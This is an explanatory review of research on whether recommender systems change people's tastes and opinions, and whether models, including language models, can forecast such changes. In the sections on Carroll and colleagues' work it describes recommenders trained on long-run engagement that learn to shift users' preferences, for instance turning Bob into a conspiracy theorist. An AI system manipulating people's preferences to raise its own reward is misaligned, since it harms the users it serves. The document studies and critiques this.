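Experiments can measure a recommender's influence directly. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether the predicted ratings that some services show beside an item affect the ratings people then give.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a situation comedy, which lasted about 24 minutes. Some of them saw a made-up prediction that they would give it 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. The average ratings were:

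| When the prediction appeared | Low prediction | High prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode, before rating | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as an early test version | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars. Showing a high prediction before the episode led to ratings 0.70 stars higher than showing a low one. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the difference shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant.

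In the second experiment, the researchers took predictions from a working recommender and raised or lowered them by 1.5 stars for some participants. Relative to the true predictions, ratings were about half a star higher in the raised group than in the lowered group. In the third, 61 people rated jokes shown with predictions that the researchers had altered by various amounts. On average, each star added to the prediction raised the rating by 0.35 stars, and each star taken away lowered it by about as much.

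Showing people predicted ratings makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would give a joke 3 stars if she saw no prediction, and the system predicts 4.5. If she sees the prediction, she will give the joke about 3.5 stars. The measured error falls from 1.5 stars to about 1, although the system has no more information about her sense of humour. If the service then trains on her rating, it will also overestimate how much she likes similar jokes.

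The evidence that people's preferences changed is much weaker. In the first experiment, the prediction had about the same effect when people saw it after the episode, too late to change how much they had enjoyed watching it. This suggests that the prediction influenced how people turned their experience into a number. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later study by the same team, supports this reading. Showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number reduced the bias but did not remove it, so part of the bias came from the prediction and the rating using the same kind of scale.

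The experiments also had no follow-up session, so we don't know whether a participant who saw a high prediction would have rated the comedy more highly a week later or been more likely to watch another episode.

### Six weeks with a new genre

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, came closer to measuring a change in taste. They recruited Spotify users online and asked each to choose a genre to explore from a list of 13, which put the genres furthest from the user's current taste at the top. Classical music was the most popular choice.

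The researchers randomly assigned each user a playlist from the chosen genre that was either typical of the genre or closer to the user's existing taste. In three later sessions over six weeks, users could move a slider between "typical" and "personalised" to create new playlists. Of the 338 participants who completed at least the first two sessions, 251 completed all four.

The starting playlist affected what people chose next, but the effect faded after the second session. In that session, those who had started with the typical playlist set the slider 0.08 closer to "typical" on a scale from 0 to 1. Interest in the playlists also declined. After the first session, 86 per cent of users said they had listened to the playlist at least twice, compared with 55 per cent after the third.

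Liang and Willemsen compared each user's most-played Spotify tracks at the start and end of the study to see whether their listening outside the tool had changed. They measured how far these tracks were from the chosen genre in energy, mood, danceability and acoustic sound. Spotify scores each quality from 0 to 1, so the largest possible distance is 2. The average distance fell by 0.034 over the six weeks, which was statistically significant but small.

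The tool may not have caused this fall. The study had no group that went without the tool, and all the participants had chosen a genre they were curious about, so some might have explored it anyway. Chance may also have contributed. If, at the start, a user's most-played tracks happened to be unusually far from classical music, classical would be more likely to appear near the top of her list, and her listening would probably have moved closer to it even without the tool. Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that they can't separate the tool's effect from outside influences.

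The random choice of starting playlist gives firmer evidence. People who began with the typical playlist moved further towards the genre than those who began with the personalised one, so the recommendations seem to have affected what people listened to. But the study's playlists were on Spotify, and playing them may have added tracks to users' most-played lists. Someone who played the classical playlist just for the study could appear to be moving towards classical music even if she didn't like it.

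The last measurement took place while people were still using the tool. Another one some months after the study could have helped to show whether they had acquired a taste for the genre. The change was also smaller among people who used Spotify every day, probably because six weeks with a few extra playlists added little to all the other music they played.

### Political videos and political feeds

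The largest experiments are about political opinions. Opinions are not quite the same as preferences, but these experiments show how much a recommender can change something people care about.

In 2025, Liu, Hu and colleagues published four experiments in *PNAS* with almost 9,000 participants in total. They built a website that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. They altered the recommendations so that some participants saw a balanced mix of political videos and others saw a mix that leaned to one side. Participants chose what to watch, then answered questions about policy.

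The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's opinions, even though the slant was much cruder than anything a real service is likely to introduce. This is good evidence that a short session of one-sided recommendations doesn't usually change people's minds. As the researchers stress, it is weaker evidence about long-term use.

Small effects are also hard to detect. A comparison of two groups of 1,000 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.125 standard deviations. If one session moved opinions by 0.02 standard deviations, most experiments of that size would miss it. An effect that small could still matter a great deal if it lasted and accumulated over hundreds of sessions.

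An experiment on the social network X lasted longer and found a clearer effect. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to one of two feeds for seven weeks. One showed posts in chronological order, and the other used X's algorithm to select and rank them. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

Switching from the time-ordered feed to the algorithmic one led people to use X more and made their opinions more conservative on several current issues, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party identification and hostility towards the other side, which are among the most settled political attitudes, did not change significantly.

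Moving people in the other direction, from the algorithmic feed to the time-ordered one, had no comparable effect. One explanation is that the algorithm's influence lasts after people stop using it. It led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the time-ordered feed. But the evidence that this influence lasts is indirect, because the people who left the algorithmic feed were not the people whose opinions had moved during the experiment, and the two groups had chosen different feeds beforehand.

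In an earlier experiment, researchers switched off the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram for some users for three months around the 2020 American election, and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. The asymmetry helps to explain this result, because if an algorithm's effects persist, switching it off reveals little about what it did to people when they first used it. The result is therefore weaker evidence that such algorithms have little influence than many people took it to be.

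### Large influence or small?

Researchers disagree about how much recommenders shape tastes. According to *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025), recent evidence is mixed and inconclusive on whether recommenders reinforce people's existing preferences.

Recommenders may have only a small influence, because people favour the familiar without much encouragement. In an experiment with news articles, *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) found that users in every group were more likely to click on articles that resembled what they had already seen. Users engaged more with novel articles when an algorithm selected them than when they saw signals from other people. If someone's listening narrows while she uses a recommender, it might have narrowed without one, or narrowed more if she had followed her friends instead.

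People also resist or ignore recommendations. They discounted predictions from a system they thought was unreliable, and users in the music study soon moved away from the settings they started with. Each service also competes with other services and with what people hear from friends.

The argument for a large influence relies mainly on time and scale. No experiment described here lasted more than three months, while many people use the same service for years. If the shift in the music study continued at the same rate for two years, it would grow from 0.034 to about 0.6, a substantial change in what someone listens to. But the experiment is also consistent with a shift that came from curiosity and stopped growing when the study ended, in which case it would stay at 0.034 or disappear.

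Feedback can also change what is available to choose from. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) describes an artificial market in which participants created images after seeing the 12 most recent ones. When they could also see how popular the images were, the market became less diverse on all three of the study's measures. A recommender that favours what is already popular might have a similar effect on musicians, although the study tested popularity figures rather than personalised recommendations. An experiment that changes the recommendations of a few thousand listeners would not detect this effect, because musicians would go on making music for everyone else.

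Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different outcomes. Seeing a predicted rating can move a person's own rating by half a star within an hour. Changing which posts people see can shift their views on current issues within seven weeks, while their party identification stays the same. These findings are compatible because a rating of a new comedy is based on one viewing, while party identification is often based on decades of experience. If so, recommenders should have the most influence over tastes that people have hardly begun to form, such as a teenager's taste in music or anyone's view of a new genre. The experiments so far don't test this directly.

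The effect of recommendations also depends on what is being recommended. Hearing a disliked song again may make someone like it more, but a person who dislikes a political argument may have reasons to reject it that repetition won't necessarily weaken. A study of political videos is therefore a poor guide to music, whether or not it finds an effect.

In a stronger test, researchers would randomly assign listeners to different recommendations for a year and then give everyone the same ones. If one group had heard much more jazz and still chose more of it six months after the switch, the recommender would have had a lasting effect. The researchers would also need to clear the playlists and followed artists that listeners had added during the year, or at least measure how much these contributed. Otherwise, listeners might still be playing jazz because of what old recommendations had left in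 their accounts, which is also why X users kept seeing activists' posts.

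## Can a model predict how people would change under a recommender not yet in use?

An experiment can show how a recommender changes people's tastes only after some of them have used it. A service may want to know sooner, especially if a new recommender could change tastes in ways its users would object to. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that learns from old records how preferences respond to what people see, then simulates how the same people's preferences would change under the new recommender.

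Some researchers worry most about recommenders trained to maximise engagement over a long period. Suppose jazz fans choose more predictably than pop fans, so a service can please them more easily. Turning a pop fan into a jazz fan would then raise her total engagement, even if her engagement fell at first. A recommender could learn to do this without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the total.

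### From choices to hidden preferences and back

The method treats a user's preferences as a hidden embedding that changes over time. At each step the recommender shows her a selection of items, called a slate, and she picks one. The item's value to her is the dot product of her embedding and the item's. Carroll and colleagues call this value "engagement".

The service records the slates and the picks but never sees the embedding. To infer it, the method needs a rule for how preferences produce choices, and the researchers assume a standard one from economics:

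chance of picking an item ∝ its share of the slate × e^(β × score)

The number β sets how consistently people pick what they like best. Suppose a slate is half the chart single from earlier, which scores 0.73 for our pop listener, and half the jazz album, which scores 0.18. She picks the single 63 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 90 per cent of the time if β is 4.

The researchers then train a transformer on old logs. At each point in a user's history, it takes the slates and choices so far as input and produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule converts this into a probability for each item in the next slate. Training adjusts the transformer until the items people picked get high probabilities. The researchers don't supply a rule for how preferences change, so the transformer has to learn one from how choices follow earlier slates.

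To simulate a new recommender, a program repeats four steps:

1. The new recommender chooses a slate, given the user's history.
2. The transformer estimates her preferences, and the choice rule gives the probability of each pick.
3. The program draws a pick at random according to those probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the pick to her history and returns to the first step.

Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of her preferences at each future step. From the second round on, the history includes picks the program generated, so an early error can affect everything after it.

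The old recommender may already have influenced a user's recorded history. To estimate what her preferences would be now if the new recommender had been in use from the start, the method uses another network to infer her initial preferences from her later choices, then simulates how they would change under the new recommender. In the tests, these estimates for individual users were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

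### A test on simulated users

Nobody can look up a real person's preferences to check a forecast, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle. An item scores 1 if it points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at right angles to them, and −1 if it points the opposite way. All the users' preferences started near 130 degrees.

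The simulated users adapt to what they see, following an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences. A user expects later slates to exaggerate the mix in the current one, so if the current slate is 60 per cent jazz, she expects later ones to be 77 per cent jazz. She then tends to move towards preferences that those slates would satisfy, while still giving weight to what she values now.

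The researchers deliberately built this world so that a recommender could increase engagement by shifting people's preferences. The value of β varied around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270 degrees. Users near 270 degrees chose very consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. That point was 140 degrees from where the users began.

The researchers trained the transformer on 7,500 simulated user histories of ten steps each and checked it on another 2,500. Its estimates of users' next preferences were close to those of an oracle, which calculated them using the true rules for how the simulated users changed, and stayed close when the researchers gave the method a somewhat inaccurate β. The model also reproduced how the preferences of 1,000 users would spread out under a recommender that showed random items, although no recommender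 in the logs behaved exactly that way.

### Three sets of preferences, one set of picks

Engagement gives no credit or blame for changing someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore score each recommender in three ways. All three use the items that people picked under that recommender, but they value the items by different preferences:

- the preferences the user has at that moment, which gives ordinary engagement
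- the preferences she started with
- the preferences she would have had by then if she had seen random recommendations

The researchers call the last of these "natural preference shifts". Ideally, they would know how her preferences would develop if she could see and consider everything in the catalogue. Random slates are a practical substitute, since they at least don't steer her on purpose. But they aren't neutral, because in a catalogue that is 80 per cent pop, random recommendations are mostly pop too.

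A penalised recommender is trained to maximise the sum of the three scores instead of engagement alone. The table shows average totals per user. "Short-sighted" recommenders optimise for only the next pick, and "long-horizon" ones optimise for all future picks.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
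| Long-horizon, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving people's preferences away from where they started and into one region. Judged by their initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing were worth about zero. An item at 270 degrees scores 1 for a user whose preferences have moved there, but −0.77 by the same user's earlier preferences at 130 degrees. With random recommendations, people's preferences tended to drift the other way, towards 80 degrees, and the item scores −0.98 by those preferences.

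The penalty prevented most of this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though few businesses would consider a 30 per cent drop small. Users' tastes still shifted somewhat under the penalised recommender, and what they picked scored higher by their initial preferences than by their current ones.

### When the model has to do the scoring

The scores in the table are based on the simulated users' true preferences, and the recommenders were trained directly on those users. A real service would have to use the learned model for both scoring and training.

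For the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, the learned model was far too optimistic:

| Measure | True score | Learned model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| Natural shifts | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 |

A service relying on these estimates would have concluded that people were getting things they would have liked anyway, when the opposite was true. The error was largest on the measure meant to detect unwanted shifts.

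The model could still distinguish the two kinds of long-horizon recommender. It estimated a score of 14.87 for the penalised one, well above the 8.91 for the unpenalised one. A penalised recommender trained entirely on users generated by the model scored 15.52 with the simulation's "real" users, close to the 16.05 scored by one trained on those users directly. So in this simulation the model could identify the safer of two very different recommenders, but it couldn't reliably estimate how far the worse one would shift people's preferences.

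### Why real logs would be harder

The logs in this test were unusually informative because what people saw did not depend on what they liked, much as in a randomised experiment. In half of the histories, the recommender chose each slate at random from 72 types. In the other half, it showed an even mix of everything 80 per cent of the time and a random slate otherwise. In a real service's logs, the people who saw the most jazz are mostly those who the service predicted would like it, so it is harder to separate the effect of hearing jazz from an existing taste for it.

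These logs were also much closer to the random baseline than to the logs of a recommender that steers. If a program picks ten slates at random, the chance that all ten are centred in a given quarter of the circle is about one in a million. So a recommender that pushes steadily in one direction would produce histories that were very rare in the transformer's training data, which may be why the transformer underestimated the shift.

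On a real service, records from an old recommender can fail to show how strongly people would react to a new one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a short-video platform in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. It raised late-night use by 14.75 per cent. They explain that the old recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content for its records to show how much they would watch. The recommender learned from these users' responses to the campaign and kept showing them related videos afterwards, and the extra use lasted for weeks. A forecast from the old logs would probably have missed this demand, and it would also have needed to simulate what the recommender would learn.

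A model that assumes the wrong β in its choice rule can also mistake more consistent choosing for a stronger taste. If our listener picks the single 63 per cent of the time, a β of 1 implies that its score is 0.55 higher than the album's, while a β of 4 implies a difference of only 0.14. Carroll and colleagues argue that some assumption about the choice rule is almost unavoidable, because using choices alone to learn both that rule and how hidden preferences change seems too difficult.

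Even the right rule may leave the preferences uncertain. One model might estimate that a listener is indifferent between pop and jazz. Another might estimate that she strongly prefers one of them, with even odds on which. Both predict a 50 per cent chance that she picks jazz next. Her later picks would help to distinguish these two cases, but some pairs of explanations are harder to tell apart.

### What a check on behaviour could show

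With real people, researchers can compare the model's predictions only with what people do or report. That comparison is still useful because, in the simulation, a model with a less accurate choice rule also predicted picks less well. A service could therefore test several rules on its own data and keep the one that predicts picks best.

A harder test would use a recommender absent from the model's training data. Before launch, researchers would record the model's forecast. For example, it might predict that after six months, people using the new recommender will pick jazz from a half-jazz slate 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people using the old one. The researchers could then randomly assign people to the two recommenders and show everyone the same slates at the end. If the forecast came true, the model would have predicted how exposure changes choices, though not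 necessarily how it changes the preferences behind them.

### Predictions with real users

Netflix has made predictions about recommenders it was not using and tested its model against an experiment. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues modelled five weeks of viewing by about 2 million American users. In their model, a title's appeal depends on the viewer's taste, calculated from everything she has watched, plus a bonus if the title is prominent on her home page. Including the bonus lets the researchers separate the effect of taste from the effect of placement. They estimated it from differences in recommendations that viewers' recorded characteristics and histories did not explain, such as those produced by Netflix's random exploration.

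The model predicts that engagement, here the chance that someone watches anything on a given day, would change as follows:

| Replacement for the current recommender | Predicted change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% |
| The most popular titles | −12% |
| Basic matrix factorisation | −4% |

For the test, Netflix assigned people to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as films or scripted shows, and less of everything else. The model predicted where viewing would go when some titles became less prominent, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

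This is good evidence that a model can predict how people respond to modest changes in what they see. The experiment didn't test replacing the whole recommender, which is a much larger change. Zielnicki and colleagues note that the true losses could be greater, because people might stop trusting a worse recommender. The experiment also measured what people watched, not whether their tastes had changed.

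Some methods predict outcomes under a new recommender without modelling taste. They reweight the old recommender's logs to resemble what the new one would show. If the old recommender showed a jazz album in 10 per cent of cases and the new one would show it in 50 per cent, each logged case where the album was shown counts five times. If the old one showed it in only 0.1 per cent of cases, each counts 500 times, and a few listeners largely determine the estimate. If the old one never showed the album, the logs contain no cases to reweight.

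Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, made such estimates less erratic by basing the weights on people's early reactions, such as clicks and likes. They used old logs and the first week of an experiment on a music service to predict streams in the third week. The experiment covered three recommenders and about four million users. Their method's squared error was 8 to 13 per cent lower than the next best method's. But the method assumes that people respond the same way in the old logs and the experiment, and Saito and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if tastes vary with the seasons. It would also fail if tastes changed lastingly between the two periods.

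Reweighting also can't measure an outcome that the logs don't contain. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) found reweighting reliable only when the outcome of interest matched the logged behaviour. So a log of plays is a poor basis for estimating what people will come to value.

Other researchers replace real users with simulated ones. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) built users from language models, gave them the histories of real customers of a food recommendation service, and reran 55 past experiments. The number of pages these simulated users visited tracked the real results more closely than page visits in earlier simulators did. The simulated users are therefore useful for deciding which recommenders to test on real people. They are less promising for forecasting changes in taste because, according to Bougie and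 colleagues, the simulations may miss abrupt shifts in preference.

Simulations can also build in the change they are supposed to study. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, start from real film data but use their own model of how interests develop. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) estimates the parameters of an addiction model, then uses the model to test ways of reducing compulsive viewing. It measures a video's appeal by how likely the user is to click on it and how much of it she watches, so a video she values could get the same score as one she watches compulsively.

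### Which preferences should judge the change?

Suppose a service could predict perfectly that one recommender would keep our listener a pop fan and another would turn her into a jazz fan. By the tastes she would have at the time, the jazz album would score 0.82 and the pop single 0.73, so her engagement would be higher if her tastes changed. By her initial tastes, the album scores only 0.18. By her undisturbed tastes, the better choice depends on whether she would have come to like jazz anyway. Her engagement could be the same whether she was delighted with her new taste or resented having been steered into it.

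*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for AI systems in general. In its model, a person has several possible states of mind, each with its own reward function, which assigns a value to everything the system might do. The system's actions can also move the person from one state to another.

In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and each time the system shows him some, he values it at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at +100. If doing nothing counts as zero, ten showings in a row are worth:

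| Whose preferences judge each showing | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the time | 800 |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 |
| Bob's if the system had left him alone | −1,000 |

Recommenders trained to maximise long-run engagement in effect use Bob's preferences at the time. One bad showing subtracts 100, and from the third showing on, the gains from changing his preferences have made up for that loss.

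People often see things more clearly in hindsight, which is a reason to judge a recommender by their final preferences. But a recommender judged this way does well if it changes people so that they approve of what it did. Even showing something once is worthwhile by this standard.

Serving people's initial preferences can trap them, although it seems safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to change his mind. Serving initial preferences also doesn't always stop the system from influencing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

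Judging by undisturbed preferences allows for people who would have changed anyway, but it gives a system no credit for helping someone develop further than she would have alone, which is the purpose of a good teacher or therapist. It also doesn't help in Derek's case, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

Optimizing a recommender only for short-term results isn't a reliable solution. It removes the incentive for slow manipulation that would improve results later, but it also ignores delayed harms. Clickbait attracts a click now and makes people trust the service less afterwards, so only optimizing for longer-term results discourages it.

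The paper's most cautious proposal allows only behaviour that every possible self of a person considers at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves only doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits influence that people might reasonably object to or is too cautious to be of much use.

More data would not settle whether a change in someone's preferences is acceptable. Bob's numbers could equally describe a listener who hates difficult music at first, would refuse it if asked, and later loves it, which many people would call an education. The mathematics is identical in both stories, so the reason one change seems sinister and the other welcome must come from outside the model. The 2024 analysis also assumes that the system already knows all the reward functions and how they change, so even perfect forecasts would not solve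 the problem. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's changing preferences should count.

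## Can language models forecast changes in a person's preferences?

Most of the forecasting models described so far learn from clicks, plays and ratings. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from an enormous amount of text, much of it about people's lives. They therefore have some general knowledge of how lives and tastes develop, such as how people spend their evenings after having a baby. They can also use the reasons people give for their preferences. If a listener writes that she is tired of pop because every song sounds the same, her explanation is a clue to what she might like next that her play counts don't contain. Because language models can read descriptions, they can also make predictions about a new podcast that has no listeners yet.

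Researchers have tested language models on three tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is recalling a change, as when the listener tells an assistant in March that she now prefers jazz and the assistant has to act on this in June. The second is simulating her present answers, such as her response to a survey question that nobody has asked her. The third is forecasting, while she is still happy with pop, that she will come to like jazz. A model can do well at recall or simulation without being able to forecast.

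### Remembering that a preference has changed

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, a test of recall. It contains long conversation histories between a chatbot and 20 invented people whose preferences change. In one example, a fan of Italian food says she now prefers Mediterranean cooking, and later mentions that she went to an Italian restaurant the day before. The model must choose which of four replies best fits her current preferences.

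In April 2025, the best of 15 models, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose correctly about 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The averages across all 15 models varied with the type of question:

| What the question tests | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recalling why a preference changed | 72% |
| Tracing how a preference changed over time | 62% |
| Recalling facts the user shared | 46% |
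| Recognising the latest preference | 43% |
| Recommending something that fits current preferences | 43% |

The models were much better at recalling the history of a preference than at using its latest version. But the invented users state their new preferences, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can track changes, not forecast them.

Real users often reveal their preferences indirectly, for example in an email they want a chatbot to polish. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test built around such hints, with 1,000 invented users. In December 2025, OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, scored between 37 and 48 per cent. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to keep short notes on each user, and it reached 55 per cent. The OpenAI models averaged 40.1 per cent accuracy on fixed preferences and 35.4 per cent on changing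 ones, though results on changing ones varied widely.

The models were also more accurate on preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user (48.9 per cent) than on preferences that went against it (33.0 per cent). This suggests that general knowledge may help a service forecast the preferences of people whose tastes develop in the usual way, but could mislead it about people whose tastes change unexpectedly.

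### When an event implies a new preference

The HorizonBench test, by Li and colleagues, comes closer to forecasting. Its simulated users mention life events without saying how these changed their preferences. One user likes to explore ideas through Socratic questioning, but prefers direct advice after she becomes a chief executive. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose among five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

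Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 25 models in 2026, at 52.8 per cent. Ten models scored below 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Scores could fall this low because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had all answered wrongly without seeing the conversations. This filter removes questions that a model could answer from general expectations alone, so it tends to lower the scores of models that rely on them.

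On questions about changed preferences, 29.2 per cent of the models' wrong answers were the old preference, compared with 25 per cent if the errors had been spread evenly. The models were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on these questions than on those about unchanged preferences. Both differences are small, so most of the test's difficulty has little to do with change.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences, giving them only the relevant conversations. These included the one about the event and any later ones that reflected the new preference. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0 per cent, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models often failed to infer a change from the conversations, though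 they could use it once the user had stated it.

Searching the history for relevant passages didn't help either. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5 per cent of the questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1 per cent. Someone who talks about her promotion uses few of the words in a later question about being liked.

Inferring the "right" change here may not amount to a good forecast, because a language model invented both the events and the new preferences. When three people read a sample of 60 events, a majority picked the intended new preference in 86.7 per cent of cases, so the changes seem natural. But real chief executives may still enjoy Socratic questions. Among the real people in the same study, only 17.5 per cent of planned events led to several large changes in preference, whereas 59 per cent of the test's questions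 concern a preference that has changed. A model that learned to predict a change after every event could therefore do well on the test but badly with real people.

Using real conversations avoids the need to invent preference changes, but the conversations rarely show exactly when or why a preference changed. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real dialogues, also found that current models have difficulty with preference drift.

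### Simulating a person's present answers

In 2024, Park and colleagues used a language model to simulate 1,052 Americans they had interviewed. As *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) explains, they tested each simulation on survey questions it had not been given, and judged its accuracy against how consistently the real person gave the same answers when asked again.

Later researchers call such simulations digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides data for building them, from more than 2,000 Americans who answered over 500 questions. According to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), participants in the fourth round of the survey repeated 17 tasks from the earlier rounds, mostly experiments on biases in judgment. On average, their new answers matched their old ones with an accuracy of 81.72 per cent.

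The limit on a model's accuracy can be somewhat higher than a figure like this, though researchers often treat such a figure as a ceiling on the grounds that a model can't reliably match answers a person doesn't reliably repeat. Suppose someone has a 90 per cent chance of answering yes each time she is asked a question. Her two answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time. Averaging helped the genre forecasts for the same reason, since a person's usual answer is a better guide to her next one than her last answer is.

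Retest consistency is also the accuracy of the persistence baseline, which predicts that a person will repeat their last answer. A twin that comes close to this accuracy on questions it has never seen is impressive as a simulation, because it had no earlier answer to copy. But a service that already had the person's earlier answer would be more accurate if it copied that answer. To show that it could forecast change, a twin would have to predict the person's later answers better than their earlier answers do.

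A retest is also poorly suited to measuring change, since it counts every difference between the two answers as inconsistency. Researchers need to survey the same people repeatedly over years, and several now do.

Simulations have other weaknesses that matter for forecasting. *Probable but Not Valid* cites work showing that language models' answers to an international survey of values vary too little. It also cites a model trained on many years of American survey data that predicted people's missing answers well, but did worse on questions nobody had been asked. Forecasts about products and ideas that don't exist yet may have the same problem. And because companies can change a model without announcing it, a twin's answers may differ between January and June because of a software update rather than a change in the person.

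### Predicting answers years later

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested forecasts over a much longer period. They used Americans' Changing Lives, a study based on six rounds of interviews with the same people since 1986. They gave a language model a person's answers from earlier rounds, the latest in 2011, and had it predict that person's answer to a question in 2019.

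Of the 35 models tested, the best was Yi 1.5 34B, which was right 65 per cent of the time. Larger models did better, but the improvement was slow. The researchers estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power in training, and that accuracy would level off at about 77 per cent. The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, and none had the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot or a reasoning model. Ziems and colleagues don't expect their trend to predict how well today's leading reasoning models would do.

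The 65 per cent is hard to interpret as a forecast of change because the model was given the person's earlier answers to the same question. If 65 per cent of people gave the same answer in 2019 as in 2011, copying the 2011 answer would be right just as often. Ziems and colleagues compared the models with one another but not with this rule. The study also covers health and circumstances, so a correct prediction may not concern what the person wants.

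A language model's predictions about a person can depend heavily on that person's earlier answers. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) used a language model to predict how optimistic chief financial officers would be about the economy. For people with no earlier survey responses, the model's score explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in optimism. Its predictions were better for people with earlier responses, which it appeared to use. Optimism about the economy is a belief rather than a preference, but the same problem arises with tastes.

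*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses a similar design with 6,276 members of a Dutch panel, building a simulation of each person from earlier answers and testing it on later ones. Many of the repeated questions are about fairly stable things, such as personality, religion and politics. A good overall score on those questions would again be weak evidence that a model can forecast change. A more informative test would score the model only on the people whose answers changed, and count how often it wrongly predicted a change for everyone else.

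### Predicting later viewing

Language models can also write a description of a person's tastes for a recommender to use. *DEEPER Insight into Your User* (2025) judges these descriptions by how well they predict the user's behaviour in the next period, then revises them based on what the user did. The revisions track changes that have already happened, but each prediction is made before the behaviour, so the same method could test forecasts if the periods were long enough.

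*When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of users' preferences on 10,000 users of a streaming service. The simpler of its two main methods turned the title and description of everything a user had watched into embeddings and averaged them. The other had a language model summarise the user's preferences and turned that summary into an embedding. Both methods then ranked about 240,000 titles, and the researchers checked how many of the titles each user later watched appeared near the top.

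The table shows how the written summaries did relative to the simple average:

| Users | Later titles found in top 10 | Later titles found in top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −30.7% | −9.0% |
| Those who later rewatched something | −31.7% | −10.2% |
| Those who later watched only new titles | +18.7% | +9.5% |

The summaries helped only the 1,761 users whose later viewing contained nothing they had watched before. For this group, the top-100 gain was statistically significant, but the top-10 gain was not. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that an average stays close to the titles a person has seen, while a summary captures broader themes that can lead to new titles.

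This is some evidence that language models help predict unfamiliar choices, but those choices don't necessarily reflect a change in taste. Someone who watches a different thriller every week would be in the group that benefited, even though her taste hasn't changed. People with short viewing histories were also more likely to be in this group, perhaps because they had fewer past choices to repeat.

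Popularity may also explain part of the gain. The recommendations based on summaries covered about 80 per cent less of the catalogue than those based on averages, and favoured more popular titles. If people who try something new often choose popular titles, a method that recommends those titles will match more of their choices even if it captures nothing about how their tastes are developing.

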